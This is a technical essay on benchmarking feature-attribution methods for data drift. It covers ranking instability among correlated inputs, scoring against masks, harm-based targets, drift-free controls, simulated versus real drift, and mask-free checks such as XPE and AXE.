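The proof starts with two models, trained with different random seeds, that rank a pair of correlated inputs in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one input first, and a stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. The proof requires such a pair of models to exist for any two inputs in a correlated group, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that this property holds if the inputs play the same role in the data and the training procedure is random and favours neither input.

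One study measured how often importance rankings reverse by training 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer records. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2%. Some of the instability came from evaluating each model on different rows. When all the models used the same training and test data, the share of pairs that reversed more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%.

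In a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each, 68% of the datasets had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed more than 10% of the time. Caraker and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But the true share could also be lower, because a single pair above the threshold makes a dataset count as unstable. By their calculation, a pair that takes the less common order in only 5% of models still exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 40 such pairs would have about three that exceeded it by chance.

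It is also unclear how much the effects of two inputs must differ before their ranking is stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons in one of the preprint's tables, but never in a finer sweep.

For rankings of drift, the assumptions hold only in some cases. The requested amount and the instalment drifted equally and are almost interchangeable, so boosted domain classifiers with different seeds may well rank them differently. This doesn't affect a score against a mask, because the mask marks both columns 1. The score can be affected when only one of two near copies is altered. If a bug adds 1 to the instalment but not to the requested amount, the best weights are 25.3 and −24.7, and sampling noise can easily change which looks larger in magnitude.

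Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attributions over many models and reporting ties between inputs that remain indistinguishable. In their simulations, 25 models reduced reversals within a correlated group to below 1%. For the least stable breast cancer pair, averages over 25 models still reversed 30% of the time. Averaging does not correct the bias between income and card debt, because the best classifier gives income the larger weight, so well-trained classifiers will keep making the same mistake.

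Some drift methods train no model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or an exact Wasserstein attribution gives the same ranking every time for the same two samples, although new samples may change it. A test with known drift also only requires a ranking to agree with the mask, not to be faithful to every classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect score, but it does show why a user should not trust an ordering of two near copies based on a single trained classifier.

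### Scoring correlated inputs

A benchmark can give credit for flagging a column that is closely correlated with the drifted one, as Entropic Projection Alignment's correlation score does. This is reasonable if the user only wants to know roughly what changed, but it hides whether the method can find the right column. It also raises the score expected by chance. If every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.6, any wrong answer scores 0.6. The experimenters should compute the correlations on source data, because shuffling a column removes its correlations in the target data, and they should give credit for only one flagged column per drifted column.

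Another option is to group correlated inputs and add up the Shapley values within each group. In every row of the earlier table, marginal and conditional sampling give the same group total, which is 1.96 with income and about 1 without it. The total is always above card debt's 0.64. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total with a warning that the order of inputs within the group is unreliable.

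Grouping correlated columns hides which columns drifted, so an unchanged column such as income gets the same verdict as the requested amount. It also makes the test easier, since a single group containing every column would always be right. Linking every pair with a correlation above 0.5 can put weakly correlated columns in the same group. If two columns each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, their correlation with each other can be only 0.28.

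Experimenters can also keep the original scores and report them separately by level of correlation, as Kulinski and colleagues do with mutual information. This shows where a method fails. Stronger correlation makes a shuffled sensor easier to find, but it makes a column with a shifted mean harder to distinguish from the columns correlated with it. A single curve averaged over both kinds of drift could look flat and mislead readers, so each kind needs its own curve. The results also depend on how similar the inputs are in importance, as the breast cancer pairs showed.

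Strict scoring, which gives no credit for substitutes, is right when someone must repair one specific column. If the instalment column has a bug, an engineer sent to check the requested amount will find nothing wrong with it, even though the two columns have a correlation of 0.98. AUC is too lenient here. Suppose one of ten columns is faulty, and a method always ranks that column and its near copy in the first two places, in random order. Its AUC averages 0.94, but it ranks the faulty column first only half the time.

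A strict test must still be possible to pass. In Case C, for example, the data are not enough to identify which of the two columns the logging error scrambled, so the mask should count the pair as the right answer. For other faults, the benchmark can report both the strict score and the group score. A method that finds the right group in 95% of runs and the right column in 50% is still useful to an engineer who can inspect both columns, but software that repairs the first column on the list would damage a working one in half of all cases.

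## What a good score leaves unproved

Even under strict scoring, a good score shows only that a method found the inputs the experimenter altered. Someone who runs a model may care more about which changes harmed its performance and whether the method would work as well on naturally occurring drift.

### Altered inputs that do no harm

A method's score can depend on which columns the mask marks. Suppose an experimenter alters ten of 40 columns, and the model uses only six of the ten. Method A flags those six, and method B flags all ten. If the mask marks all ten altered columns, B has a perfect score and A has a sensitivity of 0.6. If it marks only the six that the model uses, A has a perfect score and B has a precision of 0.6. The salary test had the same problem, because years of experience drifted but hardly affected the predictions.

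In the breaking-point test in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, for example, a trained classifier broke down for only one of the five inputs with the highest SHAP values. The classifier uses a survey of technology workers to predict whether someone has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. The researchers weakened each link in a causal model of the survey by up to 50%, in 20 steps. They counted the classifier as broken once its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, stayed below 0.7 for three steps in a row.

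The model failed when the link for one input, how far a person's condition interferes with work, weakened by 28%. If all five links had weakened together, a mask marking the drifting inputs would contain five ones. A method that attributed the whole failure to work interference would probably be right, but its sensitivity would be 0.2 because it identified only one of the five inputs.

The SHAP ranking cannot distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, as the researchers conclude about SHAP in general, but the SHAP values are more informative. Work interference had a mean absolute SHAP value of 2.06, about six times the 0.34 of the next input. Halving a link that the classifier barely relies on does little damage. The threshold also hides smaller losses. Precision started at about 0.78, so a fall to 0.71 would not count as a failure.

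To score a method on harm, the experimenter can restore each altered column's original values and record how much the model's loss falls. If the altered columns interact, Shapley values computed with the known originals divide the total fall in loss among them. Publishing these amounts beside the mask lets readers see whether a method matches the amounts or the mask.

The choice of harm measure matters too. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) compared how SHAP rankings changed after drift with the alarms of a domain classifier. When the study added random noise to the numerical columns of a consumer spending survey, the domain classifier raised an alarm on every batch, but the five most important inputs of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, and their order did not change.

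Zafar and colleagues describe this stability as a blind spot, but the forest's AUC for predicting the label fell only from 87.00 to 86.99 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The drift had done no measurable harm, so there was little to find in an explanation of the model. Scoring the SHAP ranking against a mask of noisy columns would penalise it for missing a change in the data, although SHAP was used to explain the model.

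Their synthetic dataset is a better example of misleading stability. Noise lowered the forest's AUC from 94.7 to 84.6, but the top five inputs again kept their order. A ranking of inputs by how much a model relies on them can therefore stay the same whether or not drift is causing errors.

In another experiment, Zafar and colleagues made age and race drift in records used to predict reoffending. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points for both the protected group and everyone else. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for everyone else. This drift would count as mild under a target based on accuracy but severe under one based on false positives.

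### Errors from the model and from the estimate

A score can also look wrong because of the trained model or a small sample. Suppose a model trained on the lender's data wrongly adds two percentage points of risk to evening applications. The share of evening applications rises by 30 percentage points, so the column's Shapley value for the average prediction is 0.6 percentage points. The lender's original formula has no such term, so a key based on it would count the score as an error, even though the score correctly describes the trained model.

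Sampling causes errors even when the model is known. With 500 applicants per period, the share with a long-held job varies by chance, so under the original formula the job column's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.15 points around its true value of zero.

An experimenter can separate these causes by running the same test in stages.

| Model | Data | What a disagreement with the known answer shows |
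|---|---|---|
| Known formula | Exact distributions | The attribution score answers a different question from the mask |
| Known formula | Samples | The estimate is inaccurate |
| Trained model | Same samples | The trained model differs from the formula |

The stages also show which remedy to try. More data would reduce the error in the job column, but the domain classifier would still give unchanged income a large weight because the columns are correlated.

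When the drift comes from a simulator, the simulator needs its own check. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* first applied its procedure to a small synthetic dataset on lung cancer with a known causal graph, and recovered the graph exactly. For the survey, whose true graph is unknown, it repeated the main simulation with three other graphs, one of them deliberately implausible. The classifier broke at a weakening between 30% and 40% in every case.

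They infer that the weakness comes from the classifier, not the graph. That seems reasonable, but 50 repeated simulations with the original graph gave a 95% interval from 21% to 44%, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of the graph.

A drift-free control shows what a method reports when there is nothing to find. Zafar and colleagues ran no such control and leave it to future work. Their system combines a domain classifier, an estimate of the model's performance and two comparisons of explanations, and it flags the model for an audit if any one of them raises an alarm. It flagged the model in all 22 combinations of dataset, drift and model, but a system that always flagged the model would have produced the same result.

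The missing control also weakens their case for one of the explanation methods, a small decision tree that imitates the model. They found that the tree's most important inputs were much more sensitive to drift than SHAP's. But they fitted a new tree to the drifted data, and small trees can change a lot from one sample to the next even without drift. Fitting trees to two samples from the same period would show how much of the change came from drift.

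The survey simulation changed only the relation between the inputs and the label, so it happens to provide a control for methods that look for changed inputs. One monitor raised an alarm whenever the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, exceeded 0.1 for any of the 22 inputs. It raised alarms at 14 of the 21 steps. The researchers attribute these alarms to sampling noise, which is plausible with 22 inputs checked at each step.

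Sampling noise may not explain all of the results, though. In a separate set of Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, age alone differed significantly from the reference data at eight of the 21 steps, when about one such result would be expected by chance at the 5% level. Either the simulated ages differ slightly from the reference ages, or the reference sample was unusual. A control is safer if the experimenter draws a new pair of samples from the same simulator each time.

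### How real drift differs from simulated drift

Most simulated drift is sudden and affects columns the experimenter chose. *TabFSBench* simulates failed sensors by replacing whole columns with their training averages, often in order of importance. Such faults do occur, but drift can also be a slow change in many inputs at once.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* uses data on online card payments with 376 inputs, split into a training period and four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The share of inputs that differed significantly from the training period was 54% in the first later period, 70% in the second, 61% in the third and 65% in the fourth, so it did not rise steadily.

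Most of the differences may have been tiny, because with samples this large, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level. The largest gap in each period was between 0.16 and 0.23, smaller than the 0.30 gap in the lender's two drifted columns. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was about three to six times the median, so some inputs evidently changed much more than the rest.

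This is only one dataset, but it is a difficult case for a mask. If the experimenter marks every significant difference, more than half the inputs count as drifted, and a larger sample would add more. Marking only the large differences requires an arbitrary cut-off. A graded target suits such data better. Methods that assume few inputs drifted, such as DataFix, which stops once it has removed half of the columns, may also do worse on such data than on benchmarks.

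Zafar and colleagues tested both real and simulated drift on the same spending survey, so the two can be compared directly. In one experiment, they trained models on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, when the pandemic changed how people spent money. In another, they mixed the years and simulated drift by multiplying and shifting the columns at random.

| Model | Drift | AUC before and after | Share of the top three SHAP inputs still in place |
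|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Real, 2020 | 85.9, 84.5 | 100% |
| Random forest | Simulated | 87.0, 86.6 | 33% |
| Boosted trees | Real, 2020 | 85.6, 82.9 | 33% |
| Boosted trees | Simulated | 85.4, 79.5 | 100% |

Under the simulated drift, the random forest's SHAP ranking appears sensitive and the boosted trees' ranking appears stable. Under the real drift, the opposite appears true. One survey cannot establish a general rule, and nobody knows which inputs were responsible for the drift in 2020, but the comparison shows that a conclusion based on a single kind of simulated drift can be unreliable.

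The ranking of attribution methods on simulated drift may not hold on real drift. It can change even between simulated tests, as it did when DataFix was compared with the gradient methods of Kulinski and colleagues. Some failures should carry over to real drift because they follow from what a method measures. For example, a test that examines one column at a time cannot detect a shuffled column in simulated or real data, because shuffling leaves the column's distribution unchanged.

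Experimenters can make their tests more realistic by adding known changes to data that are already drifting. Kulinski and colleagues did this with household energy readings and missed most of the attacks they added. Past incidents with documented repairs would be even better. If an engineer fixed a sensor on a recorded date, the data from before and after the repair contain a real fault with a known location.

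### Checks that need no mask

When nobody knows which inputs are responsible, researchers can test whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when they undo part of the drift. Decker and colleagues developed several such checks for their own method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE).

XPE uses the same optimal-transport matching as their Shapley values for predictions, but measures the model's loss instead. If the new row $x$ matches the old row $x'$, whose label is $y'$, the value of a set of inputs $S$ is the loss with old values outside $S$:

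$$v(S) = L\bigl(f(x_S,\, x'_{S^c}),\, y'\bigr).$$

The Shapley values of $v$ divide the expected change in loss among the inputs. XPE needs no labels from the target data because it assumes that each new row has the same label as the old row matched to it. If the label probabilities of matched rows differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss lies between −1 and 1, the error in the estimated average loss is at most $2\varepsilon$.

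That assumption holds for a dirty camera lens, which doesn't change what is in the picture. It fails for the lender's layoffs because the old labels come from a time when a long-held job still reduced the risk, so XPE would estimate no extra loss from the job column. A second version, XPPE, replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is. It needs no labels, but it cannot detect the effect of the layoffs either.

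**Shift-faithfulness** measures whether the attributions predict how much performance recovers when some of the inputs return to their old values. The experimenter draws many random sets $K$ of the same size and computes

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{K}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in K}\varphi_i,\;\; L\bigl(f(x),y\bigr) - L\bigl(f(x'_K,\, x_{K^c}),\,y'\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$ and $y$ is the true label of the new row. Suppose three inputs have attributions of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and shifting each one back alone reduces the loss by 0.28, 0.14 and 0. The correlation is 0.98. It would still be 0.98 if all the attributions were ten times as large, so a high value does not show that their size is right.

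**Remove, retrain and shift** deletes the 5% of inputs with the highest attributions from each row, retrains the model, and measures how much of the loss caused by the shift remains. A score of 0 means the shift no longer does harm, 1 means it does as much harm as before, and a score above 1 means it does more.

**Complexity** is the entropy of the attributions' absolute values, scaled to add up to 1. It is 0 when one input has all the attribution and highest when every input has the same amount. Decker and colleagues treat low values as better because a short explanation is easier to act on.

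The tests of XPE used four sets of small images with eight kinds of corruption, such as fog, dots and changes in brightness. One of the two baselines takes the difference between the ordinary Shapley values of matched rows. The other keeps the ordinary Shapley values only for inputs whose distribution changed significantly. Each cell of the table gives the average shift-faithfulness, followed by the score for remove, retrain and shift.

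| Images | XPE | XPPE | Difference in Shapley values | Shapley values of drifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.67, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.78 | 0.16, 2.12 | 0.16, 1.87 |
| Clothing | 0.72, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.03, 0.77 | 0.04, 0.78 |
| Organ scans | 0.54, 0.48 | 0.25, 0.64 | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.56 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.56, 0.96 | 0.31, 0.92 | 0.03, 2.00 | 0.04, 5.05 |

XPE had the highest shift-faithfulness in 31 of the 32 combinations of images and corruption. On the chest X-rays, however, removing the pixels it highlighted left 96% of the harm in place. The two checks also disagree about the organ scans, where the baseline in the last column had almost no shift-faithfulness but did better than XPE at remove, retrain and shift. A score for removing 5% of the pixels at random would help in judging these numbers, but Decker and colleagues do not give one.

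A low complexity score shows that an explanation is concise, not that it is accurate. On organ scans with dots, the baseline in the last column had a lower complexity than XPE (2.43 versus 3.06), but its shift-faithfulness was only 0.09. A method that gave all its attribution to one random pixel would have a perfect complexity of 0. Fog affects the whole image, so a good explanation of its effects may have to be complex.

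The results for tabular data were much weaker. Decker and colleagues took four datasets with 500 test rows each, deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the training average. They correlated the column's attribution with the true change in loss across the rows. For XPE, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and 0.43 in the other. With 500 rows, correlations of up to about 0.09 in either direction are consistent with chance. XPE beat both baselines in all eight cases, but most of its correlations were too small to be useful. XPPE did better than XPE in four cases, tied in one and did worse in three.

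They also checked whether the attributions increased with the severity of the drift. They trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only male speakers, then tested it on new groups made up of only men, equal numbers of men and women, and only women. The all-male group was the control, although its speakers were new to the model. With XPE and XPPE, but not with the baselines, the share of attribution given to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices grew with the proportion of women.

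### Objections to these checks

Shift-faithfulness may favour XPE by design. The paper defines it with the true earlier version of each row, but according to the appendix, the experiments used an estimate from the same matching that XPE uses for its attributions. The other methods must then predict the effects of replacements that XPE has already used in its calculation. Using the true earlier images for every method would remove this advantage, and they were available because the experimenters had corrupted the images themselves.

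In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this objection about explanations of single predictions. Many explanation methods change an input and observe how the output changes. A check that does the same will favour the method whose changes are most like its own. Rawal and colleagues show, for instance, that LIME is by definition the best possible method under one such check.

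Another objection is that changing one input at a time can create unrealistic rows, on which a model may behave differently. One experiment showed the danger using models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behave differently on the artificial rows created by LIME or SHAP, so that a harmless input appears responsible. One standard check changes the inputs that an explanation marks as important, and another changes those it marks as unimportant. Across ten such models, the first check failed to score the correct explanation higher three times, and the second failed seven times.

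Shifting some inputs back can also create unrealistic rows, such as a new requested amount with an old monthly instalment. The problem is smaller than with random noise, because each part of the row comes from real data. Such mixtures can also occur in practice. If an engineer repairs one of two faulty sensors, the model receives this kind of row, and the engineer wants to know what the model's loss would be.

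Retraining causes a different problem. Suppose a method correctly identifies the requested amount as the cause, and the experimenter removes that column. The retrained model can use the instalment instead, which is nearly a copy and has drifted just as far. Most of the harm will remain, so the correct explanation will get a bad score.

Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE, which neither changes inputs nor retrains the model being explained:

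1. For each row, take the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the other rows that are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original row from its outputs for the similar rows.
4. Report how often the prediction is correct.

AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten deceptive models. However, it measures whether the highlighted inputs predict the model's output, and an input can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. If a model relied on the requested amount, an explanation that highlighted the instalment instead would score almost as well.

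Comparing the highlighted inputs with randomly chosen ones is useful in any of these checks. In the card-payment analysis, replacing each transaction's most important input with its training median changed the model's score about 24 times as much as replacing a random input. With 20 inputs replaced, the ratio was still 12. This is strong evidence that the explanations identified inputs the model relied on, but it does not show whether drift in those inputs did any harm.

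### Objections to known answers

Rawal and colleagues also argue against comparing explanations with ideal ones. Researchers rarely know the ideal explanation for a real model, so they often use the coefficients of a linear model as the correct answer for every person, even when different inputs decide different people's cases. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the coefficients. A model with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, where the second input hardly matters, has the same ideal ranking as one with 0.99 and 0.98, where it matters almost as much as the first.

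The first objection is weaker when the goal is to find which inputs changed. Drift is a difference between two sets of data, so one answer for the whole dataset is appropriate, and it should not depend on the model. The objection does apply to tests of harm, which need a separate target for each model. If a method explains individual rows, the target must also vary by row. For example, an applicant who now asks for a larger loan needs a different explanation from one whose request would have been the same before the update.

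Comparing ranks alone doesn't test whether an explanation attributes the right amount to each input. When the true amounts are known, as in the exact case from *Why did the Model Fail?*, the attributed amounts can be compared with them as well.

Rawal and colleagues rely on known answers themselves. In their first example of AXE, they define a model that uses only one of its two inputs, and in their test with deceptive models, they know which attribute each model uses. Without this knowledge, they could not have shown that AXE ranks the right explanation higher. Checks without a mask can extend testing to real data, but researchers still need cases with a known answer to find out whether those checks work.

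### What a report of a test should state

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the experimenters produced it. The table lists the facts to report, with examples from a possible test on the lender's data.

| Fact to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and the definition of a drifted input | Which inputs changed, by marginal drift |
| The mask or graded target | Ones for loan size and evening application, zeros for the other eight columns |
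| How the drift arose | Both shares rise at once on a single date, and no other column responds |
| Correlations between inputs | Loan size and hour are unrelated within each period |
| The model, and the altered inputs it uses | A known formula that uses loan size but not the hour |
| The effect on the model | The average prediction rises from 10% to 13% |
| The data | 1,000 rows per period, with 200 independent pairs of samples |
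| What the experimenters tuned, and on which data | The depth of the domain classifier's trees, on separate simulated drift |
| How scores become a ranking or flags | Absolute values, average ranks for ties, and the two highest flagged |
| The score, with its ceiling and chance level | AUC, with a ceiling of 1 and a chance level of 0.5 |
| The result without drift | The share of runs with at least one flag when both samples predate the update and the threshold is fixed in advance |
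| Results for each kind of drift | Separate scores for a change in one column and a change in correlation |
| Missing results | The number of runs that failed, ran out of time or had an undefined score |
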